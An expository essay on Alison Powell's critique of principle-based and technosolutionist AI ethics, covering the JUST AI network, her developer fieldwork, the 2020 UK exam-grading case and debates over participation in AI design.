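# Alison Powell's critique of principle-based and technosolutionist AI ethics

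## What does Powell think is wrong with principles and technical fixes?

Alison Powell, an associate professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE), makes two connected criticisms of AI ethics. She argues that lists of high-level principles, many of which companies and public bodies published in the late 2010s, push questions of justice and power out of the discussion. She also objects to technosolutionism, which treats social problems as ones that better technology can solve. She writes about "data and AI" broadly, from damp sensors to exam grading, and published her main work on the subject between 2020 and 2023.

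Powell came to AI ethics through research on how people's values influence the way they build technology. Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, the notice for a talk she gave there, describes this research and her fifteen years of work on open-source projects, open hardware and community-based innovation. On 5 February 2020, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a UK public research funder, announced that she would lead a new network called JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI), according to Research Professional News' *New JUST AI network aims to establish a multidisciplinary research base* (2020). The council's partner was the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent think tank on data and AI. Its director, Carly Kind, said Powell was chosen for her knowledge of how people, technology and ethics interrelate, as Computer Weekly's *Research network for ethical AI launched in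 the UK* reported. The partners initially planned for one year, but according to her LSE profile, Powell directed the network until 2023.

### What an AI ethics principle is

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of value that an organisation says will guide its use of AI. A principle of fairness might commit a company to building systems that do not treat people worse because of their race or sex. Under a principle of transparency, the company would tell people when a system has made a decision about them, and on what basis. These statements are deliberately brief because the same sentence has to cover both a hiring tool and a traffic model. As a result, an engineer with a particular dataset and a deadline learns little from them about what to do. The difference between the principles an organisation endorses and what its people and systems do is known as the principles-to-practice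 gap.

Powell introduced the network in an essay, "Beginning 'JUST AI'", which she opens by declaring that the world has just seen the "Year of the AI Ethics Framework". She meant that dozens of documents had appeared with principles to guide corporations and other large entities in "doing the right thing". The label is ironic. In the next sentence she says that the digital world is still full of inequalities, and she goes on to say that another set of principles will not help much. She names none of the documents in the essay, but in a later book chapter, *Data Ethics in Practice* (2023), she gives Google's 2018 ethics charter as an example of the "vague statements" she has in mind, along with the external advisory council, popularly known as its ethics board, that the company launched in 2019 and abandoned after a week.

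### The argument of the founding essay

"Beginning 'JUST AI'" is more a statement of intent than a philosophical paper, and readers have to piece its argument together from several paragraphs. Powell holds that ethical principles are addressed to companies and other large bodies, which can use them to improve themselves without changing their investors' expectations, their power or the injustice around them. On this view, work on ethics crowds out justice and the common good, which depend on those things. Powell argues for some of these claims and only asserts the others.

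Her description of the audience is a reasonable observation about the corporate documents she is thinking of. She developed it in *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute. There she writes that putting ethics into operation, especially inside technology companies, has mostly meant working out what powerful actors "ought" to do and dealing with consequences instead of processes. Ethics then becomes a matter of "setting better expectations of the powerful". Under this approach, a company that uses a model to turn down job applicants should treat them well, but the applicants have no part in deciding what good treatment is or whether a model should sort them in the first place.

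The founding essay is more tentative about self-improvement. Powell asks whether "virtuous self-improvement" can do much to change technology while companies are so powerful, venture capitalists expect their returns and injustice continues, but she leaves the question open. She doesn't say outright that publishing principles is a kind of self-improvement, though her remark that technology cultures often present doing good as a core value suggests the connection. The reason for her doubt is easy to see in a hypothetical start-up. Its founders may sincerely want to collect less data about their users. But if their investors have paid for fast growth, and growth depends on the data, publishing values on the company's website doesn't change the terms of the investment.

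The founding 2020 essay asserts that commercial pressure overrides good intentions, but doesn't demonstrate it. A year later, Powell (2021) was still cautious in *JUST AI*, a progress report on the network, writing that debates about commercial AI ethics run into the difficulty of reconciling principles with the market, and that some people doubt it can be done. Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, studied Babylon Health, a start-up that worked with the UK's National Health Service (NHS) from 2016 until it went bankrupt in 2023. The company promised that its software and AI would bring efficiency, automated diagnosis and faster access for growing numbers of people. It also brought "blitzscaling", the practice of expanding a technology company as rapidly as possible. The announcement of a talk on the study, LSE's *Developing technology for the public interest* (2025), attributes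 the trouble to the incentives of venture-backed firms, which can conflict with the public interest principles that define the NHS. Because the study covers a single firm that failed, it cannot show how often investors' demands override a public service's values, but it does provide a concrete example of the worry about venture capital, which the 2020 essay lacked.

Powell writes that the focus on high-level principles "squeezes out justice – social, economic or racial" along with questions about the common good. This is her most important claim, but the essay supports it least. She gives no example and does not explain how the squeezing happens. Just before this, she mentions that inequality persists, but that is weak evidence because nobody could expect a year's worth of documents to have undone it. An obvious reply is that fairness is a standard item on lists of principles. Her complaint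 withstands this reply only if justice means more than fairness in the usual corporate sense and includes who holds power over a system, who gains from it, and who bears its burdens.

In *Data Ethics in Practice*, Powell draws on earlier work with colleagues to describe two ways in which organisations displace ethics. They may put it off until data collection is over, or hand it to the people responsible for compliance, who treat it as a set of rules to satisfy. She argues that justice suffers in particular because compliance problems are well specified, whereas problems of justice are "temporally dispersed and contextually specific". For example, an auditor can easily check whether a consent form exists, but a compliance audit has no obvious place to record how a scoring system gradually affects a neighbourhood over ten years.

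In the same chapter, Powell makes the harsher charge that powerful actors have already captured the phrase "data ethics" and use it to make their existing business models look legitimate and to deny that they need laws. As evidence, she points to the large data firms' ethics committees and codes of conduct. But the existence of these committees does not show why the firms set them up, so it is not enough to support a charge about motive. Her account of displacement is the better argument because it holds even when everyone involved means well.

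Powell's criticism therefore differs from the usual complaint about the gap between principles and practice. People who make that complaint generally think the principles are sound and want better methods of carrying them out. If Powell is right, a company could do everything its principles require and be no closer to answering the questions about justice.

### Technical fixes and the techno-systems frame

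Powell mentions technosolutionism in only one sentence of the founding essay, where she says the network's name points to the need for work on the social and ethical sides of AI that can cut through the "hype" and techno-solutionism surrounding AI research. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) later drew on their own experience of government consultations in the UK and Canada. They found that a sense of inevitability and hype came to dominate the consultations, at a time when "AI" was increasingly a marketing term.

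Powell makes the fuller argument in her book on smart cities, *Undoing Optimization* (2021). A smart city is one whose managers rely on networks, data and sensors to run services such as transport. Her central idea is the techno-systems frame, her term for a recurring pattern of thought that limits which futures and civic actions seem possible. Optimisation is her main example. A council that sees its city as something to optimise looks for quantities to measure and improve, and residents become useful to it as sources of measurements. In Powell's summary of the book, the ideal citizen is someone who "contributes data to processes that streamline effective delivery of services". Decisions come to depend on what data is available and which outcomes are easiest to produce.

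Powell argues that residents who gather their own data to use against the authorities often repeat the pattern. Activists who distrust the firms selling optimised cities end up sharing those firms' view of what counts as knowledge about a city. Her example is groups that audit government data to hold governments to account. Their work is independent and often critical, but they have accepted that complaints should take the form of data, partly because officials take data seriously. This favours whatever is easy to count. On websites like FixMyStreet and its American counterpart SeeClickFix, residents report potholes and broken street lights, which are easy to record with a place and a date. Because the long-term value of a library or community centre is hard to record this way, an audit can produce arguments for cutting the library's funding, though nobody in the group wanted that.

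Powell says only that auditing "can" have this effect. Her contrast between potholes and libraries explains how it would happen, but does not show how many libraries have lost money this way. One might object that residents would do even worse without data, since a council can ignore an anecdote more easily than a spreadsheet. She partly concedes this in *Data Ethics in Practice*, where she says that grassroots groups turn to data to bolster their legitimacy, but she objects to the arrangement that makes it sensible for them to do so.

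A pilot project in Knowle West, a district of Bristol, shows both the limits and the value of a technical fix. Residents of poor-quality housing there had a problem with damp. The project put sensors in some of the homes and combined the readings with council data, aiming to create a commons, a store of data that the community would hold and use for shared benefit. Residents interpreted the readings differently, and some people wanted to build businesses on the sensors. The council struggled to act on the information because, to cut costs, it had dismissed the inspector who used to judge whether a home had damp or was merely humid. No amount of sensor data would replace that inspector, but the project did show that the council had lost this expertise. Powell also reports that the friction produced solidarity between the residents, community leaders and technical experts who had to deal with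 it.

Powell says the primary question about optimisation in general is "for whom is this not optimal". The same question can be used to criticise lists of principles. A council improving its pothole response and a company improving its conduct both start from a goal that someone has already set, and people who would have set a different goal have no obvious opportunity to say so.

### The 2020 exam results

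Both criticisms apply to a case that Powell mentions in a later update on JUST AI, the downgrading of UK students' exam results in 2020. She warns that the big ethical questions, such as what is good and how people should act, can shrink into "tick-boxes of compliance", which leaves room for more "AI unfairness" of this kind. She gives the case only half a sentence, so the analysis that follows illustrates her point but is not her own.

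When the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams in 2020, England's regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, relying heavily on each school's past results. Suppose the regulator had signed up to a principle of fairness. Fairness could require that a grade mean the same in 2020 as in 2019, and that no school benefit from having generous teachers. The model served that purpose. Fairness could also require that a student's grade depend on that student's own work. The model did badly by this standard, because an excellent student at a school with a weak record could lose a grade over earlier pupils' results. Officials could have declared the model fair in good faith, since the principle does not specify which interpretation should prevail or who should choose.

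A defender of principles could reasonably answer that the fault lies in the vagueness and that a better document would have defined its terms. But somebody would still have had to choose the definitions, and the students who stood to lose by them had no part in the decision. The case is also limited as evidence, because the model used fairly conventional statistics, which count as AI only in Powell's broad sense, and her remark doesn't show that reliance on principles caused the downgrading.

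### What Powell does not claim

Powell does not reject ethics or technology. The founding essay names human flourishing as the goal of any change and proposes to treat ethics as a practice, something people do in particular settings. Powell also sympathises with people who build things. *Technology and civic engagement*, Fairbairn's summary of a 2021 event for the book, recounts Powell's example of Freifunk, a Berlin project of the early 2000s whose members learned to link their apartment buildings by wireless when internet providers struggled to serve neighbourhoods that the Wall had divided. Powell proposes a right to "minimum viable datafication" in cities, under which designers would build services to gather less data, and she states in *Data Ethics in Practice* that data ethics cannot "merely reject datafication".

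Powell usually writes about practice and experience. In *Otherwises*, she says AI ethics matters "at a level of practice and experience rather than theory". She doesn't rest her case on "lived experience" as a technical term. She uses the phrase in passing in the 2023 chapter, where she notes that some of lived experience escapes conversion into data, while other parts of it, such as climate change, reach people largely through data. Principles also have a place in her current work. According to her LSE profile, she hopes to develop and test "sociotechnical principles", including reciprocity and repairability, with communities and public sector organisations.

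## What does she mean by ethics as practice, and what is her evidence?

Powell gives her clearest account of ethics as practice in "Otherwises", her July 2021 essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute. She means that ethics lies in what people do and how they make sense of it, in a given setting and under given relations of power. The essay was the third in a series on what the arts and humanities can contribute to AI ethics, and she wrote it in response to the philosophers John Tasioulas and Shannon Vallor. All three distrust the idea that ethics means optimising something, though Powell disagrees with Tasioulas over one word.

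### Procedures or practices

Tasioulas, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, opened the series with *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed "three Ps" for AI ethics: pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism means accepting that there are many values and no single scale for adding them up. His point about procedures is that how a decision is made matters as well as how it turns out. Participation means that people take an active part in shaping their own lives and, as citizens, in governing themselves.

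Tasioulas compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A cancer patient wants an accurate diagnosis and has little reason to care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A defendant sentenced by a "robot judge" loses something even if the sentence is less biased and more consistent than a human judge's, because the machine does not share in human solidarity and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) adds that the rule of law depends on reciprocity among citizens. He doubts that even a transparent algorithm could give a defendant intelligible reasons for sending him to prison.

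Powell suggests "reframing procedures as practices". A procedure, she writes, "implies a set of power relations already in place", because somebody has set it and somebody can declare an action illegitimate for not following it. She adds that people can be "sent through" a procedure without taking any action themselves. Practices, by contrast, "come alive in the doing" and vary with place and culture. In a hypothetical benefits office that uses software to flag suspicious claims, the procedure requires a caseworker to review every flag. Someone studying the practice would ask whether caseworkers have time to disagree with the software, what happens to those who often do, and what claimants tell one another about avoiding a flag.

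Powell and Tasioulas are partly addressing different questions. Tasioulas contrasts procedures with outcomes, and he defends having a judge who gives reasons and answers for the sentence, which Powell would hardly oppose. He also objects to corporate and bureaucratic elites choosing the values in AI systems, so he shares her concern about who sets the rules. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, a later version of the essay, Tasioulas (2025) changed the second P to "processes" without saying why, but kept the argument about judges.

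They differ more seriously over whether fixed rules help people with little power. If the software wrongly flags a claimant, they are better off with a right to see the evidence and appeal to someone outside the office than with a caseworker's goodwill. Powerful people may have written those rules, but the rules bind them too. Powell's question about who sets a procedure also applies to informal practices. Someone still decides what is normal when nothing is written down, and it is harder to find out who. Powell doesn't discuss appeals or due process in the essay.

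Powell concedes that practices are "not always straightforwardly resistant" to power. If a practice can be unjust, describing it doesn't tell anyone whether to keep it. Powell needs a standard such as justice to decide that, and she wants ethics to include justice. Her proposal works better as advice about what to study. For example, an appeal protects nobody if claimants don't know about it or don't have time to use it, and finding that out requires studying what people do.

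### Franklin and Wynter

Powell takes her view of procedures partly from Ursula Franklin, a Canadian metallurgist who wrote about technology and society. In *The Real World of Technology* (1990), Franklin distinguishes two ways of organising work. In a holistic technology, one maker controls the work from beginning to end, as when a potter decides a pot's thickness while shaping it. A prescriptive technology splits the work into steps, and a different group carries out each step to someone else's specification.

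Franklin's main example is bronze casting in China around 1200 BC. Workers cast some cauldrons of 800 kilograms or more, essentially in one pour, so the potters who made the moulds had little room for judgement. She accepts that prescriptive work is efficient and has raised living standards, but she thinks it accustoms people to obeying, and calls such technologies "designs for compliance". She worries that managers now organise even teaching and care in this way, though both need constant adjustment to the individual. Powell comments that people now describe AI in similar terms.

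Franklin supports only part of Powell's case, however. Franklin regards prescriptive technology as itself a kind of practice, and she knows that informal practices can shut people out. When she joined a group of art historians to examine Chinese bronzes, they immediately took her for an outsider because she used a different kind of magnifying glass. She also admired some formal procedures, including a Canadian public inquiry into a proposed pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. The inquiry heard native residents in their own communities as well as experts, and recommended a ten-year moratorium. She also offers a seven-point checklist for public projects, beginning with whether they promote justice. Her argument is a reason to distrust procedures that leave no room for judgement, but she did not object to procedures in general.

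Powell's other source is the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter. *No Humans Involved* (Wynter, 1994), an open letter to her academic colleagues, starts from a radio report after the acquittal of the Los Angeles policemen who beat Rodney King, a Black man. According to the report, the city's judicial officials routinely used the initials N.H.I., for "no humans involved", in cases where someone had violated the rights of young, jobless Black men. Powell concludes that even frameworks that tell powerful people what they "ought" to do can deny others' humanity.

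The example shows how officials can decide who counts before anyone asks whether an action was right. But it fits awkwardly with the contrast between procedures and practices. Powell presents the label as a way of categorising police violence, whereas Wynter describes a broader, less formal habit of speech among officials. That practice was unjust, but procedure did no better, since a jury trial produced the acquittal. Wynter thinks the jurors saw young Black men much as the officials did. She traces this way of seeing to ideas about who is fully human, which universities had helped to teach.

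### Vallor and the meaning of flourishing

Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, works in virtue ethics, which asks what makes a good person and a good life and aims at human flourishing. In *Mobilising the Intellectual Resources of the Arts and Humanities*, Vallor (2021) complains that technocrats optimise everything without asking what is optimal or why optimising is good. She points out that nobody would reduce music to a search for the one optimal note. She believes good lives take many forms, but that the basic needs of humans as "dependent social animals" limit what can count as a good life. She also finds the technological imagination narrow. The science fiction fans she met at events in Silicon Valley always mentioned the same five books, and most had never read Ursula Le Guin.

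Powell agrees about the narrow imagination and also discusses Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, a novel about an anarchist planet and a capitalist one. She asks how people come to hold a different perspective and who gets to define flourishing. She acknowledges that Vallor's book considers what flourishing means in different contexts, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

Powell faces a difficulty here. If flourishing were only what people with the power to define it said it was, a critic of the N.H.I. label could offer only a rival definition. Yet Powell writes that the label removed "the very capacity for Black flourishing". This assumes that some things are bad for people whatever officials think, which is close to Vallor's position.

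### Developers and their social milieu

Powell's fieldwork comes from VIRT-EU, an EU-funded project on how developers of connected devices deal with ethics. She led the LSE's part of the project. These devices, also known as the Internet of Things, are objects such as watches and vacuum cleaners that collect data and send it over the internet. *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019) draws on more than 100 visits to developers' events and workplaces in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade between 2016 and 2018. The researchers also interviewed developers, ran design workshops, followed an accelerator (a programme that trains start-ups and prepares them to meet investors) and examined ten years of meetup records. They coded their notes in three rounds, the last to identify stances towards ethics.

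Powell and her colleagues took the idea of a social milieu from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A milieu is the setting in which people build a shared understanding of which actions are appropriate. A developer may care sincerely about privacy, but her milieu affects whether she can act on that concern or even raise it.

The researchers describe three stances toward ethics among developers. Disengaged developers gave ethics little thought beyond what the law required. One, a co-founder of a company that makes sportswear with sensors, said that "investors do not care about ethics, they care about actual products". A London meetup group had made ethics its topic once in ten years and nearly 90 meetings. Pragmatists addressed ethics where it helped the business, for example by using privacy to win customers' trust. Idealists tried to build their products around their values. One had made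 a wearable device for people with speech difficulties and didn't want the entertainment industry to use it, although she could have made money that way.

The authors stress that these stances depend on the situation and are not fixed types of person. In *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*, a post for the project, Ustek-Spilda shows how much the stances can differ. One new founder said that ethics never made it onto her "ever-growing to-do list", while other developers had refused large investments because of where the money came from.

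The fieldwork includes a good example of Powell's point about who sets a procedure. A group of developers and others wanted to create a trust mark for connected devices that met ethical standards, including for personal data and sustainable materials. The researchers observed five of its workshops over two years. Software developers, mostly white men, far outnumbered everyone else and had the loudest voices. They voted for specific items that a company could tick off, and resisted principles that might have undermined existing business practices. The group eventually replaced its whole privacy section with eight principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

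Yet the same fieldwork suggests that a procedure with legal force can change practice. Meetups on complying with the GDPR were much more common than meetups on ethics, and developers described how they could aggregate and anonymise personal data to satisfy the law. The authors regret that developers said far less about why the data might need this protection.

### Three gaps in "technology for good"

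In 2022, Powell, Funda Ustek-Spilda, Sebastián Lehuedé and Irina Shklovski published *Addressing ethical gaps in 'Technology for Good'*, a study of start-ups that claim a social purpose. Between 2017 and 2020, they interviewed people and took part in events in London, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Copenhagen and Belgrade, logging over 100 instances of fieldwork. Both papers come from VIRT-EU and their dates overlap, so they aren't two independent studies. The later paper also criticises the earlier one for describing the limited positions open to developers without exploring what limited them.

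The evidence consists of field notes, interviews and observations. It doesn't include a count of how many firms had each problem, or a comparison group such as start-ups that live on grants or firms with no declared social purpose. It can show how a problem arises, but not how common it is or whether venture capital makes it worse. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to a large AI company, because the firms were small and worked on connected devices.

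The authors call the first problem a "misplaced individualization of virtue". People in the sector credit goodness to a single founder or company and overlook the conditions they work in. In one accelerator, a presentation listed principles such as "be responsible" and "champion diversity", then told founders, "If your company doesn't have principles, you can fake the ones here". The speaker may have been joking, and the published field note doesn't record the tone. The researchers' longer observation of the accelerator is better evidence. Its staff assumed that a business working on technology for good was ethical, and they taught founders to pitch to investors but gave them little help with the ethical risks of their products. People in the sector also admired the apparent dedication of founders who had gone two years without pay, which depended partly on having enough money to do so.

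A second gap is that ethics guidelines often assume that whoever is responsible for a decision was free to act differently. At an event for start-up founders, women debated whether to work on their companies every waking moment, even while looking after children, or to play down their caring responsibilities so that investors would take them seriously. Founders of products for women, such as period trackers, had trouble convincing investors that a market existed. One investor, who had started a company that funds only start-ups founded by women, blamed a lack of investment for the fact that electric breast pumps had not improved since the early 1980s.

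This case is more direct evidence of unequal access to money than of unequal freedom to act ethically. The authors connect the two by arguing that people who have to play down their own experience to win funding are badly placed to raise ethical concerns that come from that experience.

The remaining gap is between good intentions and their outcomes. One participant saw that a start-up may write software quickly to test a market and then leave it running for years, with effects its makers never planned. The participant proposed a company that would "black-box" ethics into software early. If a client worried about carbon emissions, for example, the software would automatically arrange to plant trees once it reached a certain threshold. The authors object that this treats ethics as a decision that developers make once and then lock down. If the trees died, or the software harmed people in some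 other way, nothing in the design would prompt anyone to reconsider.

A rule in the code might survive a later manager who wanted to save money. The authors don't discuss this advantage of the plan, though such commercial pressure is one of the paper's main concerns. They describe only a business concept and report no results from it. Their example explains why intentions and outcomes might differ, but they didn't observe this happening.

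The researchers found the same gap in their own research. They often began conversations by saying they were interested in ethics, or by asking whether participants had faced any ethical issues at work. This made ethics seem like a special event that participants urgently needed to have encountered, and the researchers noticed people justifying their past actions in ethical terms. This weakens the evidence from interviews more than the evidence from the accelerator and the meetups, where the researchers could watch people talking to one another.

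### Care and capabilities

Powell and colleagues keep virtue ethics but combine it with two other traditions. One of these, care ethics, starts from people's dependence on one another and the work of maintaining and repairing their world. It draws attention to workers whom stories about virtuous founders leave out, such as the cleaners in Silicon Valley offices and the people in India who help train algorithms for self-driving vehicles in Europe. Care is also ongoing, so nobody can complete it with one decision at the design stage.

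The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, asks what people are really able to do and be, given their constraints. Powell and her co-authors apply it to organisations as well as individuals. They are especially interested in whether a firm can take part in public discussion of technology, including criticism of harms that occur far away or years later. At a London trade show, a logistics company's representative told them that he didn't have much to discuss about ethics because his firm complied with the GDPR. The firm had made ethical choices to encrypt its clients' data and give them "full power" over it, but he could explain these only as compliance or as an advantage over companies like Google.

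The paper gives firms few instructions. It borrows researcher Katie Shilton's idea of "values levers", which are ways of working that make values an explicit part of design discussions. For a small company that makes a home sensor, this approach might mean paying for repairs and security updates long after launch, or giving a designer the authority to refuse when a marketing manager wants more customer data. The company could also review its tree-planting rule every year with people from outside. Ustek-Spilda gives more everyday examples of decisions where care could make a difference, such as whether to pay more for sensors with rechargeable batteries or add a camera that a device may not need.

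All of this takes time or money, which the disengaged developers said they didn't have. A start-up that made these changes alone might lose its next round of funding to a competitor that hadn't. The authors therefore emphasize regulation, the distribution of resources and the industry's professional culture more than individual founders' choices. In their view, the accelerator would have to change as well as the start-ups it trained, perhaps by paying founders a living wage and examining the risks of their products before introducing the founders to investors.

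## What did JUST AI do about justice and participation, and did it work?

JUST AI gave Powell a chance to practise what she was arguing for. If lists of principles leave out justice, a research network could find people already working on it, pay some of them, and introduce them to those who study or build AI. Powell's 2021 progress report gave the network three aims: to describe the networks of people and institutions in data and AI ethics, to intervene in them to support work from diverse perspectives, and to make room for collaboration on topics such as racial justice and sustainability. She described the project as combining research with public engagement, but she did not propose to give the public a say over any AI system.

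### Mapping the field

The team first needed to know who was working on AI ethics. They ran a small survey of the UK field, took further topics from the literature, and invited researchers and practitioners to suggest keywords. For some early maps, which appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics*, they searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for "AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" and "responsible AI". They then drew one network linking papers to authors and another linking papers to journals. The four search terms produced largely separate clusters, connected by a handful of journals such as *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

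Another map covered only justice. It showed one group of papers on data justice, a field that studies how fairly people, especially those with little power, are treated in the collection and use of data, and another group on justice within AI ethics. Powell reported that the two groups were largely disconnected and that only a few authors linked them.

The map is the closest JUST AI came to producing evidence for Powell's claim that high-level principles displace justice, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It covers academic papers, whereas her complaint was about documents that guide companies. One side of the map consists of work on justice within AI ethics, so researchers in that field had not dropped the subject. The separation the map shows was also partly deliberate. According to *Advancing data justice research and practice* (2025), the first data justice scholars, at Cardiff and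 Tilburg, wanted to move beyond abstract discussions of individual privacy and algorithmic fairness and respond to inequality and exploitation. Because the map links papers through their authors, it would also not show a connection when a philosopher cites data justice research but never writes any.

In "Otherwises", her essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Powell also reported that the conversation about AI ethics was "already much bigger than many people expect". The team had searched ten years of research for papers whose abstracts included words like "ethics", "moral" and "virtue", and found contributions from bioethics, law, geography, anthropology and English, among other fields.

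The two findings are compatible, because a literature can be large and still be poorly connected. Together they suggest that AI ethics lacked ideas less than it lacked people who could carry them between disciplines, which is the job Powell gives the humanities in the essay. However, the broad search was likely to find a broad literature, because "moral" is a common word. A paper with that word in its abstract may be of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

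The team did not regard the maps as neutral. Hickman, Powell and Bard write in *The JUST AI network* (2023) that research "makes a network appear, rather than describing one that exists". That is a sensible warning about search results, but JUST AI also used its early research to make factual claims. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Call for proposals* (2020), the network said, without giving figures, that the most frequently cited papers in UK AI ethics were by White scholars and drew mainly on European and North American philosophy.

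### The racial justice fellowships

That finding prompted the network's most substantial intervention. In August 2020 it launched a £40,000 fund for projects on racial justice, with support from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI Visiting Fellowship*. It received 98 proposals and made four awards of up to £10,000 to five fellows, two of whom worked as a pair.

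The organisers designed the selection process to favour people the field had overlooked. Applicants needed no academic qualifications or institutional affiliation, and could apply with a CV and a short letter. The criteria for research projects included how much an applicant's perspective and experience differed from those already in the network, taking account of race, gender and disability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *A co-produced evaluation of the JUST AI fellowship programme* (2021) adds that the process was meant to reward emerging talent over previous funding or recognition.

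Some of the criteria worked against this aim. The call asked research applicants about their teaching materials and mentoring, which people outside universities might not have. Not all the fellows were beginners, either. Sarah Chander was a senior policy adviser at EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, by the time the fellows presented their work. Erinma Ochu and Caroline Ward, who work together as Squirrel Nation, had already held artists' residencies and won commissions. But their experience was in policy and the arts, so a search for the most cited papers in AI ethics could easily have missed them.

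The fellowships also complicate Powell's preference for practices over procedures, because people with power set the procedure for choosing the fellows. The selection board included representatives of the funders, and one of its members, Brittany Smith, worked on policy and ethics at DeepMind, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020). Yet an open call with written criteria probably reached further than the organisers' own contacts would have.

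The four projects were quite different. Yasmine Boudiaf, a creative technologist, proposed a framework for ethical data practice, a "living document" that groups that had resisted extractive practices would write and keep adding to. Irene Fubara-Manuel planned to use participatory action research, in which the people under study help direct the work, to look for anti-racist alternatives to the algorithms that sorted UK visa applications. Chander was to identify the most pervasive racial justice issues in UK data and AI policy. Squirrel Nation re-enacted the 1956 Dartmouth study, the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They held gatherings where people read key texts aloud and discussed them, then edited the recordings into a multimedia piece.

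### Working groups, fiction and "fingerprints"

JUST AI also ran three working groups. The group on rights, access and refusal brought critical disability studies into AI ethics and asked how people might refuse a technology without relying on a human rights framework. In her later update, Powell credits it with starting Crip AI, a continuing research programme. The group on deep sustainability studied the labour and raw materials that go into computing. Its members included artists, people from the technology industry and experts in environmental activism.

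The third group, on ethics in practice, took up the problem Powell had met among start-ups and asked which incentives might encourage ethical behaviour early in a product's development. Its public discussion was part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures* series. It included Mona Sloane of New York University and William Isaac of DeepMind, who have each co-written a critique of participation in AI, as well as Vallor and a data science manager from the online supermarket Ocado.

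The network also commissioned science fiction. It paired writers with researchers to work on themes such as intimacy, care and racial justice, and presented their early discussions at a public event. Audience members commented, and the writers continued working on their stories. *Almost future AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's notice for an evening of readings, argues that a system that predicts from past data can close off other possible futures, and that fiction may be able to offer alternatives. This is close to Powell's idea of a techno-systems frame. Powell doesn't report whether any of the researchers went on to do anything differently.

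Anyone could use the "reflection prototype", an online tool that asked about a person's interests, background and involvement in data and AI. After a couple of minutes, it drew a branching diagram, which the team called a fingerprint, that users could compare with other people's. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI reflection prototype*, the diagram illustrated the user's contributions to thinking on the ethics and justice of data and AI. That would suit someone who already worked on the subject, but a benefits claimant whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged would have had little reason to fill it in.

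### Who took part, and what changed

JUST AI clearly succeeded in involving researchers and artists. It paid the fellows, brought them together regularly, and let them pursue their own projects. Members of the wider public mostly took part as an audience. They could attend a salon, comment on a story or try the prototype, but none of this gave them influence over an AI system that affected them. Boudiaf's and Fubara-Manuel's proposals went further, since both would have involved people with direct experience of the problem. But helping a researcher imagine a fairer sorting tool doesn't give a visa applicant any more say over her own visa.

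The fellowships' effects are harder to judge. In November 2021, as the first round was ending, the Ada Lovelace Institute invited bids for an independent, co-produced evaluation of the selection process, the support the fellows received, and the programme's effects on them, on the institute and on the wider field. No finished evaluation appears to be publicly available. Squirrel Nation wrote a post for the institute, "Who gets to write the future?", about bringing anti-racist and creative practice to policymaking, but one pair's reflections cannot replace an evaluation of the whole programme.

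The network moved to the LSE in 2022, and the Ada Lovelace Institute gives no reason for the move. The Institute says it learned from the "pilot project" about the challenges of funding and hosting fellowships, but doesn't name them.

The only accounts of the fellowships' effect therefore come from people who ran or took part in them. Powell's LSE profile makes the strong claim that JUST AI "transformed data and AI ethics research in the UK". Someone could test part of this claim by repeating the 2021 search used for her maps and checking whether more authors now connect data justice with AI ethics. An increase would not prove that JUST AI caused it, because data justice researchers had their own reasons to turn to AI. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* describes their field as evolving to account for data's role in powering AI.

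### Participation without power

Critics of participation worry that it can make a decision look legitimate without changing who holds power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that machine learning already depends on a kind of participation, such as when people label training images for low pay or identify traffic lights to prove they are human. Most of these people receive no credit, and many don't know they are contributing. Consultation is more visible but usually brief. In cities that require workshops before approving a building project, experts may hold the workshop and ignore what residents say.

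Sloane and her co-authors think that participation can serve justice only through long partnerships, and that these conflict with how technology companies make money. A company wants to sell the same product in new places without its costs rising in proportion. But it would learn little about tenants in one city from a partnership with tenants in another, so it would have to pay for a new partnership in each. Powell found a similar conflict over scale at Babylon Health. Their objection also extends Powell's criticism of principles, since a company can add "participation" to its list of values as easily as "fairness".

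In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) illustrate this worry with an older example. British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and rules, which gave imperial rule an appearance of participation. The paper also quotes Sherry Arnstein, who devised a well-known "ladder" of participation and called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and the seventh did the research as an intern at DeepMind, so the criticism also comes from inside the industry.

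Neither group concludes that AI developers should stop involving people. Sloane and colleagues want participants to give consent, be paid and be able to opt out, and they want consultations designed for the particular setting. They also propose a searchable database of failed projects. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation should grow, partly because people who live with a system know things that its designers don't, but they warn against using participation as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

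One of their examples may be the best reply to the objection. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers helped workers understand new technologies so that their unions could negotiate over them. Those workers had bargaining power whether or not their employers were willing to listen. The example suggests that participation is worth more to people who can already penalize whoever ignores them, though it offers less hope to people without a union or something like one.

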